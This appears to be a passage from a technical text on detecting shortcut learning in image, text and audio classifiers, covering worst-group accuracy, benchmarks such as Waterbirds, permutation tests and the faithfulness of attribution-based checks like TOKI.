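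Retraining shows more about the data than about the original network. Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on pictures with pasted objects of every size, position and type of background. For the smallest objects in the centre, the gap between their own backgrounds and random ones shrank from 34 points to 8. The small objects must therefore contain enough information to identify most of them, which the network had failed to use before retraining. Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. Tongloy and Jomtarak decided against retraining on pictures from which they had deleted the pixels that mattered most for the correct class, because the pattern of missing pixels alone would have revealed the class.

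## Testing on data where the cue and the label come apart

A tester can also use real, unedited photographs in which the cue points to the wrong class. If a classifier calls every animal on grass a cow, it will mislabel camels on grass, and the ordinary label check will record those errors. But the tester needs enough of these photographs.

### Four groups and one low score

With two classes and a cue that takes two values, every photograph belongs to one of four groups. The tester calculates accuracy separately for each group, and the lowest result is the worst-group accuracy. These are made-up results for a classifier of cows and camels:

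| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 480 | 475 | 99 |
| Camel on sand | 480 | 470 | 98 |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 14 | 70 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 967 | 96.7 |

The classifier's top-1 accuracy is 96.7 per cent, and its worst-group accuracy is 40 per cent. The 12 cows it missed on sand lowered its top-1 accuracy by only 1.2 points. The average of the four group accuracies, which weights each group equally, is 77 per cent.

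The classifier scores lower on each class when the background is the one that usually goes with the other class, which is what reliance on the background would produce. A low score in one group could also mean that its photographs are hard to classify, but if sand made animals harder to recognise, the classifier should also do badly on camels on sand, and it scores 98 per cent on them.

Small groups make the result imprecise. With 20 photographs, a score of 40 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of 21 points, and the tester would need about 370 photographs of cows on sand to reduce that margin to 5 points. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes the classifier look worse than it is. If a classifier were right 80 per cent of the time in all four groups, with 20 photographs in each, the lowest score would average about 71 per cent.

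Label errors also distort accuracy more in the unusual groups. Suppose annotators mislabel five of the 480 camels on sand, about 1 per cent, as cows. The group "cow on sand" then contains these five photographs and the 20 real cows, so a fifth of its labels are wrong, and a classifier that recognised every animal would score 80 per cent on it. The tester should check the labels in the unusual groups first.

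If a dataset has no images in which the cue doesn't match the label, the tester has to make them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of this kind on handwritten digits, where each digit class had its own background texture. Simple classifiers, built on ten different ways of turning an image into numbers, averaged 98.7 per cent accuracy on new digits with the matching texture. When a digit had another class's texture, they were right 0.5 per cent of the time and chose the class associated with the texture 97.5 per cent of the time.

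### Waterbirds and later tests

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training pictures most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They used the dataset to test Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and reported much higher worst-group accuracy than with ordinary training.

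Recent Waterbirds scores for ordinary training differ widely between networks. A small network in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) had a worst-group accuracy of 7 to 9 per cent, while Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports 74.1 per cent for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a simple classifier built on a small ImageNet network correctly classified 97.3 per cent of landbirds on land but only 56.5 per cent of waterbirds on land. Reports of a Waterbirds score should therefore describe the network and its training.

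Worst-group accuracy measures a network's predictions, so it does not detect information about the background that the network may hold but not use. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared networks with similar ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds. One training method made the background harder to read from the network's internal values but did not improve worst-group accuracy.

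In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran a harsher test on five other data sets. One, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. They chose 1,000 images for training and validation so that 98 per cent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancer from the other. The test set had 1,700 images for each combination of tissue type and hospital. They treated three other data sets in a similar way and used the fifth, photographs of ovarian follicles, unchanged.

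| Data set | Task | Cue | Validation accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 94.0 | 7.3 |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 92.0 | 38.2 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer or healthy | Hospital's colour | 99.0 | 9.2 |
| Follicles | Early or growing | Size of the follicle | 89.3 | 48.1 |

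The cancer classifier had the highest validation accuracy, but it was right about fewer than one in ten images in its worst group. In the four data sets whose correlations the researchers deliberately made extreme, the networks relied least on gender, probably because it is harder to recognise than a colour or a watermark. Because those correlations are extreme, the gaps in these four data sets do not show how large the problem is in ordinary data. The researchers did not add the correlation in the follicle images, and the gap there is still 41 points.

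Worst-group accuracy would have hidden the problem if calculated on the training images, and measured it only roughly if calculated on the validation set. The cancer classifier scored 100 per cent in every training group because it had memorised the eight images in each small group. The validation set had only two images in each small group, so the score for each of these groups could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Delzer and Bender consider model selection on so few images unreliable.

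### The case for ordinary accuracy

Recording cues and collecting unusual photographs is expensive, and there is good evidence that it is often unnecessary. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on the data they were developed for and on data from other sources. Models that did better on the first also did better on the second. The relation was strong for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and it held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

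Models can lose accuracy on new data even when their scores there are predictable. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 per cent on familiar photographs and 60, 67 and 74 per cent on new ones. All three lose at least 16 points, but they keep their order, and their new scores plotted against their familiar ones form a straight line. A tester could predict from that line that a fourth model with 88 per cent on the familiar photographs will score about 71 per cent on the new ones.

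Miller and colleagues mostly found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on new data. If shortcuts were a serious problem, models that relied on them more should have moved down the ranking on new data, because a shortcut raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it where the cue fails. The relation between the two accuracies was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for tissue images from Camelyon17, which is also the source of the cancer classifier's images.

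Methods designed to make models work on new data have also had trouble beating ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each drawn from several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. A developer could reasonably conclude from both studies that the best way to get a model that works on new data is to pick the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

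### New data that keeps the old cue

Salaudeen (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, replies that the new data in these comparisons often do not test for shortcuts, because data from another place can still contain the same link between cue and label.

Suppose one model recognises the animal and is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere, while another uses only the background and is right whenever the animal has its usual background. In the familiar photographs, 95 per cent of the animals do, so the background model scores 95 per cent. On a new farm where 93 per cent do, it scores 93 per cent and still seems better. The model that recognises the animal scores higher only when fewer than 90 per cent of the animals have their usual background. If half do, it still scores 90 per cent, while the background model scores 50.

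A tester can measure how often the cue agrees with the label in the original data and in the new data. If the two rates are about the same, the new data may test the effect of different cameras or weather, but not the effect of losing the cue.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data, combined with many features unrelated to the class, can also make models' accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with their accuracy on new data. They prove a lower limit on a simple linear classifier's error on new data.

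None of this refutes the results of Miller and colleagues. Their finding still helps a developer who expects new data like theirs, with the old cues largely intact. It is much less reassuring for a hospital about to replace the X-ray machine that a classifier may depend on.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Even when the relation holds for a whole data set, it can fail for part of it. Suppose the new data consist of 750 usual and 250 unusual photographs:

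| Model | Familiar data (%) | Usual new photographs (%) | Unusual new photographs (%) | All new photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 50 | 72.5 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 40 | 77.5 |

Looking at the last column, a tester would choose model C, which is the worst of the three on a quarter of the photographs.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding such photographs without knowing the cue. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, describes the procedure. Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and measured their accuracy there. He then ran them on labelled data from a second setting and searched for examples that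 the models most accurate in the first setting tended to get wrong. The researchers set aside the examples that models misclassified most, so that they wouldn't mistake difficult images for evidence of shortcuts.

The model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. In chest X-rays, for instance, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

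The 75 per cent is compatible with a positive relation overall because the average also depends on how large the differences are. If better models lose 2 points on three quarters of the images and gain 10 on the rest, they still gain 1 point on average (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2). In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the overall relation "can be an artifact" of mixing unlike examples. In an earlier version, they wrote "often".

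A reversal is a reason to look at the images, but it does not prove that a shortcut is the cause. Wrong labels also cause reversals, because a better model is more likely to recognise what the image shows and so disagree with the label. Setting aside the images that models misclassify most often probably removes some of these cases. A search through many images will also find some reversals by chance, so the tester should check them with models not used in the search. The method needs many models and labels for the new data, so a hospital with one purchased classifier can't easily run it, though the hospital can use subsets that the researchers have published.

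### Looking for cues that nobody has named

OODSelect finds images, but people must work out what they have in common. Delzer and Bender tried to have a program sort images by cue. It grouped images with similar attribution maps, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the blue strips in the aeroplane photographs. It worked reliably only for the simple pictures of squares. In one set of unsmiling faces, it assigned 30 to the group with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. It sorted blond people by background colour when the researchers were looking for gender, and some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture. The networks may have used both of these cues, but the researchers had not planned to test for them.

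Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, starts from the network's mistakes:

1. It compares pictures that the network got wrong or was unsure about with pictures of the same class that it classified correctly and with high confidence.
2. A vision-language model writes captions for both sets. A language model turns the differences into guesses about the context, such as "water in the background".
3. An editing program adds or removes the suspected cue, and a second model checks that the object is still there.
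4. The method keeps a guess only if the edit changes the network's scores by more than a control edit does.
5. The network then trains on edited pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

The method identified the background as the cue on Waterbirds and gender as the cue on CelebA, using only the classifier's mistakes. It also found both cues in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures where the background and a nearby object correlate with the class. Alavi scored the method with keywords fixed in advance, and it succeeded on four of five data sets under a lenient rule and on two under a strict rule. The strict score was lower mostly because that rule did not accept plurals.

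The results depended on what the edits were compared with. When Alavi compared them only with small changes such as flipping or cropping, the method also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. After seeing these first results, he made placebo edits the standard of comparison, and the method then confirmed none of the 30.

Finding a cue was easier than making good pictures without it. The table shows worst-group accuracy after different kinds of training. Last-layer retraining adjusts only the final layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. Both this method and Group DRO need somebody to record the cue, but ShortcutProbe does not.

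| Training | Waterbirds (%) | UrbanCars (%) | CelebA (%) | Spawrious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 |
| MD-PEEL, ready-made edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | Not run | Not run |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 |

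The ready-made edits, such as an exact swap of the background, come with the benchmarks. The method only had to pick the right one, so the scores of 93.5 and 94.1 are not evidence that it can remove a cue for which no edit has been prepared. With generated edits, it improved on ordinary training by 6 points on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. Only 14 to 43 per cent of the generated edits that passed the check had changed the type of background. All of these benchmarks also contain cues that researchers already knew about.

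No method can always find shortcuts from the training data alone. As Alavi notes, two explanations of how the data arose can fit it equally well but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Someone has to supply further information, such as data collected in another place or a decision about which evidence is relevant.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

The table also shows that a method's success on one shortcut benchmark does not reliably predict its success on another. ShortcutProbe raises worst-group accuracy by 68 points on UrbanCars but does not improve it on Spawrious, where the cue is the location. Last-layer retraining scores 6 points higher than Group DRO on Waterbirds but 8 points lower on Spawrious.

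Delzer and Bender found even larger differences with a method that adds generated counterexamples to the training data. They tested it on versions of their data in which the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.0 to 84.4 per cent on the smiling faces and fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent on the tissue images.

The benchmarks differ in the cue they use, how strongly it correlates with the label, and how many training examples break that correlation. A developer who wants to remove hospital-specific colour from tissue images should therefore give more weight to results on similar images than to a high score on Waterbirds. A method's average score across all the benchmarks may not reflect its performance on any one of them.

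### Cues that work together

Testing one cue at a time can miss a failure that happens when two cues mislead at once. Alavi analyses a simple model in which the evidence from each feature adds up, with a weight that depends on how often the feature agrees with the label:

weight = ln(share that agrees ÷ share that disagrees)

Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of bird pictures, a watermark agrees in 90 per cent, and the visible bird in 99 per cent. The weights are 2.94, 2.20 and 4.60. A feature that points to the right class adds its weight and one that points to the wrong class subtracts it, and the prediction is correct if the total is above zero:

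| Misleading cues | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 + 2.94 + 2.20 = 9.74 | Correct |
| Background | 4.60 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 3.86 | Correct |
| Watermark | 4.60 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 5.34 | Correct |
| Both | 4.60 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −0.54 | Wrong |

This classifier passes a test on misleading backgrounds and another on misleading watermarks, but fails on pictures that have both. To catch this, the tester needs a group of pictures for every combination of class and cue values. Two classes and two cues with two values each make 8 groups, and four such cues make 32. At 400 pictures per group, 32 groups require 12,800 pictures.

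Real networks behave similarly. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds and trained a ResNet-50 on it. The network scored 98.9 per cent on ordinary test pictures and 66.5 per cent in its worst group. Training it to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Those pictures had the usual background, which had helped the network classify them correctly despite the watermark. Training the network to ignore both cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2 per cent.

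### Retraining on permuted labels

In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) propose a check that changes the labels and keeps the images. It is meant for datasets with thousands of images from only a few sources, such as patients or strains of bacteria. A network can learn to recognise each strain and memorise its label, and will then do well on held-out images of the same strains without having learned anything that the strains in a class share.

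Suppose a tester has images of ten strains, five of which resist an antibiotic. The tester deals out the ten labels again at random, so that every image of a strain gets the same new label, then trains a new network and tests it on those labels. There are 252 ways to choose five strains out of ten, including the real one. The result is a p-value:

p = number of labellings with accuracy at least as high as the real one ÷ number of possible labellings

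If the network learned a real sign of resistance, it should do worse on most of the false labels, and p should be small. If it memorised strains, it will learn any labelling about equally well.

The test assumes that the sources are independent of each other and that all the images from one source have the same label. It also needs enough sources. These are some of the results on real bacteria:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | p | Lowest possible p |
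|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or not, microscope images | 72.0 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| One species or another, microscope images | 77.0 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Resistant *Staphylococcus* or not, light spectra | 80.2 | 0.80 | 0.1 |

The third task has the highest accuracy, 80.2 per cent, but the weakest evidence. Its data come from five strains, two of them resistant. There are only ten ways to assign those labels, so even a perfect classifier could not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-value of 0.80 is a good reason not to trust the accuracy, but five strains are too few to show that the spectra contain no sign of resistance.

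The p-value also depends on the network. On another task with light spectra, a simple network had an accuracy of 75.0 per cent and a p-value of 0.105, while an improved one had 77.8 per cent and 0.001. A high p-value may therefore mean only that the network was too weak to find the signal.

A low p-value does not show that the signal is relevant evidence. In one experiment, Wadduwage and colleagues divided ten kinds of clothing into two arbitrary classes. A small network reached 93.7 per cent accuracy with a p-value of 0.41, since it could memorise any division. When they gave every item in one class a strong red tint, accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent and the p-value fell to 0.008. They wanted the network to find the tint, but a tint caused by a faulty camera would have given the same result. If all the farms with cows had grass and all the farms with camels had sand, a classifier that used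 the background would also get a low p-value.

The check is therefore useful against memorised sources but much less useful against a cue that a whole class shares. For the first task in the table, retraining on all the labellings took almost 11 hours, which the researchers cut to about 23 minutes by training most of the network once, without labels. A tester with enough patients or strains can check for the same problem more directly by keeping some of them entirely out of training. Wadduwage and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which splitting the data by image instead of by patient or scan volume inflated accuracy by up to 30 per cent.

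### What a pass covers

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 96 per cent of 400 images of cows on grass and 94 per cent of 400 images of cows on sand. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of 3 points, so the data are consistent with sand having no effect on accuracy or lowering it by up to 5 points. If camels give a similar result, the tester can say that accuracy depends little on whether the background is grass or sand, but would need a separate test for snow.

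The result does not extend to other cues. Alavi added eight artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs, including a coloured tint and a patch in the corner, and trained a network to ignore four of the cues. A test of only those four would have shown an improvement, but on pictures where only the other four were misleading, the network's accuracy was 42 points lower than before the training.

Checking whether predictions change can also miss cues that support the same prediction. When all eight cues were present, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven outweighed it. Testing each cue this way detected none of them in three of five runs, but measuring the change in the network's scores revealed all eight.

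When a classifier passes, the tester should report which cues and combinations were tested and how many pictures were in each group. A chest X-ray classifier that does equally well with every style of letter and every type of machine may still be using shoulder position, and the tester will not know until somebody sorts the X-rays by that as well.

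## Using explanations to judge correct predictions

Sorting or editing inputs tests only the cues that the tester already suspects. An attribution method can suggest others, because it scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. If the highest scores for a chest X-ray classifier fall on the patients' shoulders, the tester has a reason to test shoulder position as a cue.

Some researchers use the scores to pass or fail correct predictions automatically. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to people. A program can check plausibility by comparing an explanation with what people expect, but a plausible explanation supports a conclusion about what evidence the model used only if it is also faithful.

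### How LIME scores words

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, records the probability of the predicted class for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

probability ≈ baseline + sum of the scores of the words still present

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and consider only three of its words: "slow", "back" and "through". There are eight ways to keep or delete them, with these made-up results:

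| Words still present | Copies | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "slow" and at least one of "back" and "through" | 3 | 0.95 |
| At least one of "back" and "through", without "slow" | 3 | 0.90 |
| Only "slow" | 1 | 0.35 |
| None of the three | 1 | 0.30 |

If every copy counts equally, the best-fitting score for a word is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "back" that is 0.925 − 0.625 = 0.30. "Through" also scores 0.30, and "slow" scores 0.05. In practice, LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original text.

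Other methods can score the same prediction differently. Word omission deletes one word at a time from the full text and measures how far the probability falls. Deleting either "back" or "through" leaves the probability unchanged here because the other word is still present, so both score 0, while "slow" scores 0.05. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word would change the output.

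One simple rule for using the scores as a second test oracle is to pass a correct prediction if the words related to the class have at least as high a total score as the unrelated words. If "slow" is the only related word in the example, the same classifier's prediction for the same review fails with LIME's scores (0.05 against 0.60) and passes with word omission's (0.05 against 0).

### TOKI, step by step

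Nguyen Tung and colleagues use this rule in TOKI, a program that checks correct predictions by text classifiers. The difficult part is deciding automatically which words are related to a class. Comparing each word with the class name misses indirect links. For example, "extension" has little obvious connection with "computer", but it is closely related to "file", which is related to "computer". TOKI therefore prepares a list of keywords for each class:

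1. It runs an attribution method on the training texts that the classifier labels correctly.
2. It collects the contributing words for each class and averages their scores.
3. It turns the words into embeddings, lists of numbers like those from a text encoder, and groups the words that are close together.
4. It keeps each group whose average embedding is close enough to that of the class name. All the words in those groups become keywords.

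To decide what counts as close enough, the researchers looked for the threshold that best separated about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from 32,000 random pairs of words.

TOKI can then check a new prediction by scoring the words in the text and matching each contributing word with the most similar word it collected during training. If the match is a keyword, the new word counts as related to the class. The prediction passes if the related words' total score is at least as high as that of the unrelated words. Because any one set of embeddings may be biased, TOKI uses six and takes a vote.

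The Amazon review that the classifier correctly labelled negative fails this check, because its highest-scoring words, "back", "the", "anything" and "through", are unrelated to the class.

When the researchers compared words directly with the class name instead of using keyword lists, accuracy on a set of hate-speech predictions fell from 93.3 to 10.3 per cent, because the program rejected nearly everything. The rule can also pass a prediction when almost half of the total score comes from unrelated words. And it works only if the class names have a meaning, since a name like "category 3" gives the program nothing to compare words with.

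### How well TOKI agrees with people

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on about 8,000 correct predictions marked as trustworthy or untrustworthy, most of them taken from earlier studies. For movie reviews and newsgroup posts, crowd workers had seen texts with the highest-scoring words highlighted and guessed the classifier's answer. A prediction counted as trustworthy if they guessed correctly and confidently. For posts about mental health and hate speech, people had marked the words that justified the label, and a prediction counted as trustworthy if at least half the words in its explanation were among those marked. For software issue reports, other researchers had rated the explanations. Three annotators judged the remaining 245 predictions directly.

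The table compares TOKI, using LIME, with a rule that passes a prediction if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9. It also shows the accuracy if every prediction is passed. The last column gives the share of TOKI's rejections that were right, calculated from the published rates.

| Predictions | Number (untrustworthy) | Pass everything (%) | Confidence rule (%) | TOKI (%) | TOKI's rejections that were right (%) |
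|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies and newsgroups | 358 (47) | 86.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 79 |
| Mental health | 1,945 (739) | 62.0 | 61.5 | 87.8 | 89 |
| Hate speech | 3,306 (304) | 90.8 | 64.0 | 93.3 | 63 |
| Issue reports | 2,232 (45) | 98.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 28 |
| Newly annotated | 245 (19) | 92.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 50 |

The abstract gives TOKI's accuracy as 142 per cent higher than the confidence rule's, but the relative gains calculated from these figures range from 1.5 per cent on the issue reports to 46 per cent on hate speech. A rule that accepted every prediction as trustworthy would be more accurate than TOKI on the issue reports and equally accurate on the newly annotated predictions. It would also miss every untrustworthy prediction, while TOKI caught 64 to 78 per cent of them. But when untrustworthy predictions are rare, most rejections can be false alarms: of the roughly 112 predictions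 TOKI rejected on the issue reports, 31 were untrustworthy.

The researchers chose TOKI's grouping threshold and the confidence cut-off of 0.9 because they worked well on this benchmark, so both checks may do worse on new data. TOKI's accuracy also depends on the attribution method. On the mental-health posts, it was 87.8 per cent with LIME, 73.5 per cent with word omission and 53.9 per cent with gradients. LIME is slow, though. Checking the hate-speech predictions with it took more than five days on a laptop, compared with 82 minutes for word omission.

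A larger problem is that the benchmark's marks record only how plausible the explanations look to people. Nobody edited the 8,000 texts to test whether the classifiers had depended on the high-scoring words. The results therefore show that TOKI's judgments of plausibility often match people's, but not how often TOKI is right about the evidence behind a prediction.

### Why confidence and robustness tests are not enough

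Between 76 and 99 per cent of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were trustworthy, depending on the data set, but so were 51 to 92 per cent of those with a confidence below 0.8. On the newly annotated predictions, the confidence rule identified only 2 of the 19 untrustworthy ones, and confidence separated trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions slightly worse than chance. This is not surprising, because a shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer in training will also produce high softmax values.

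Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that a robustness test, which checks that small changes don't alter the prediction, can miss reliance on irrelevant words. They tried to change the prediction for the Amazon review with TextAttack, a program that searches for misleading edits. They also replaced ten words by hand, including "back" with "end" and "through" with "by". The classifier still labelled every version negative, so the prediction passed the test, although LIME's scores suggested it relied on irrelevant words.

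The argument is sound in principle, since a shortcut can survive any edit that leaves it in place, but this example gives it mixed support. The label did not change in the handmade version, which no longer contained "back", "anything" or "through", so those words cannot have been necessary. In an earlier trial, however, deleting some of the high-scoring words had changed the label. The classifier may therefore respond differently to a missing word than to a replaced one, but one review is not enough to settle this.

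The researchers also used TOKI's word lists to attack the classifiers. They replaced words related to the class with similar words that score lower for it, and unrelated words with similar words that score high for other classes. On Amazon reviews, this succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts, against 18.7 per cent for an established method that picks synonyms by meaning alone. The scores must therefore carry some information about what affects these classifiers. However, the researchers attacked random texts instead of the predictions TOKI had rejected, so the experiment does not show whether TOKI's individual rejections were right. Some replacements, such as "stressors" for "depression", also changed the meaning.

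### Grouping explanations over a whole dataset

A single explanation rarely proves much, and reading thousands of them is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar attribution maps. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extends this idea to sound and describes the groups in words.

Researchers trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. In one version of the training data for applause, every applause clip also contained laughter, and in another version none did. They made similar pairs of data sets for the other four sounds.

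To explain a prediction, the researchers split the clip into segments of a tenth of a second, replaced some of them with silence, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A second model used many such trials to estimate how important each segment was. The researchers kept roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described what remained in words. For each class, a language model took each audio-language model's captions of 30 clips and picked out five concepts that recurred in that class and distinguished it from the others. The researchers kept only the concepts picked out from the captions of at least three of the six models.

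They checked separately whether each classifier had learned the shortcut by testing it on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Their published score averages performance on the target sound and on all other sounds. Only the target clips differed between the two tests, so the loss on those clips is twice the fall in the average:

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Fall in target clips recognised without it (points) | Related concept found |
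|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 15 | "Laughter" |
| Bird | Wind | 35 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 26 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 54 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | No clear change | None |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", and somebody would have to listen to the clips to identify that sound as wind. None of the accompanying sounds appeared in the lists for classifiers trained without them.

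This is good evidence that grouped explanations can point to a real shortcut, but the test was fairly easy. Every applause clip in the first version contained laughter, so laughter could appear in the important segments just because it overlapped with the clapping. Clocks and dogs were the only pair for which the accompanying sound was present but the classifier had not learned to use it, and one case is too few to estimate how often the method would identify a harmless sound as a shortcut.

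It also produced false leads. The list for the classifier trained on applause without laughter included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to captioning models mislabeling applause, and "beep" to music that sounded odd after their own procedure cut it into pieces. They consider "crowd noise" a possible shortcut, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related tags, but they did not test whether the classifier depended on it.

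### Looking for cues inside the network

Another source of evidence is the network's internal units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, score each neuron near the output by how much it focuses on a known cue. They use Grad-CAM, a method that makes a heat map of the image regions that affect a unit, and calculate:

neuron's score = average over images of (highlighted area on the cue ÷ whole highlighted area)

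They applied this to skin photographs in which nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers did. A ResNet-18 trained on these photographs correctly classified only 37 per cent of cancers when the researchers added a patch. Switching off the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised this to just 40 per cent. Retraining the last layer raised it to 71 per cent, although the neurons' average score hardly changed (from 0.40 to 0.39). A high score therefore shows that a neuron responds to the patch, but not how much the final prediction depends on it. The researchers had trouble finding neurons in vision transformers that focused clearly on the cue.

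Claims about internal units can also depend on small choices in the analysis. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied models that predict the next step of short logical proofs. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that preserve a prediction when everything else is switched off. They also compared two models' ten highest-ranked attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.67 when the program broke ties by list order and 0.03 when it broke them at random. Anyone who claims that two classifiers use the same internal evidence should therefore state how they handled ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

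### When an explanation looks better than the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues gave an early warning that attribution maps can be unfaithful. They erased what trained image networks had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers, then recalculated the maps. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object, so they could look convincing without depending on anything the network had learned. Other methods, including Grad-CAM, passed the test.

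In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied what happens when developers train a network to have good explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that often indicated the class: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the strongest version, the cue matched the class 95 per cent of the time.

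They compared ways of using an outline of the clothing during training. Two of the methods act on the explanation, one by penalising attribution outside the clothing and the other by pushing the attribution map to match the outline. Another method, called Sufficiency, adds pictures that show only the clothing to the training data.

To measure behaviour, the researchers tested the networks on pictures in which the cue no longer predicted the class. They also tested them on the clothing alone and on the cue alone, and calculated:

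foreground preference = accuracy on the clothing alone − accuracy on the cue alone

A network that scores 50 per cent on the clothing and 80 per cent on the shortcut cue has a preference of −30 points, meaning it does better with the cue than with the clothing.

The methods that act on the explanation raised the average share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy without the helpful cue by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the explanations less but raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best when the cue was a square or a background, because showing only the clothing removes those cues. A tint also covers the clothing, so Sufficiency could not remove it cleanly.

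The researchers also tested faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their attribution scores. If the scores are faithful, altering the highest-scoring pixels should affect the output soonest. On this measure, explanations of the original network that pointed to the coloured square could be highly faithful, because the network did use the square. Their implausibility was useful to a tester because it showed that the network was relying on the wrong feature. After training with a combination of methods, the network relied more on the clothing and its explanations shifted towards the clothing even further, but the faithfulness scores fell, which suggests that the explanations improved more than the network's behaviour did.

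This matters for any check like TOKI, because if developers train against the same explanations that the tester later uses, a network can pass more often even though its predictions still depend on much the same evidence. Testing with another type of explanation may help, since the improvements carried over well to other gradient methods but less well to LIME. A direct test on altered pictures is safer. Dembinsky and colleagues used small artificial pictures with a known outline and cue. They note that explanation training can still be useful when the target explanation reflects real causes.

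### Reasons that a model states in words

Multimodal models can state their reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons reflect the evidence behind an answer. They gave four fairly small models an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and asked whether the image was persuasive. The correct answer was the judgement shared by at least three quarters of the human raters.

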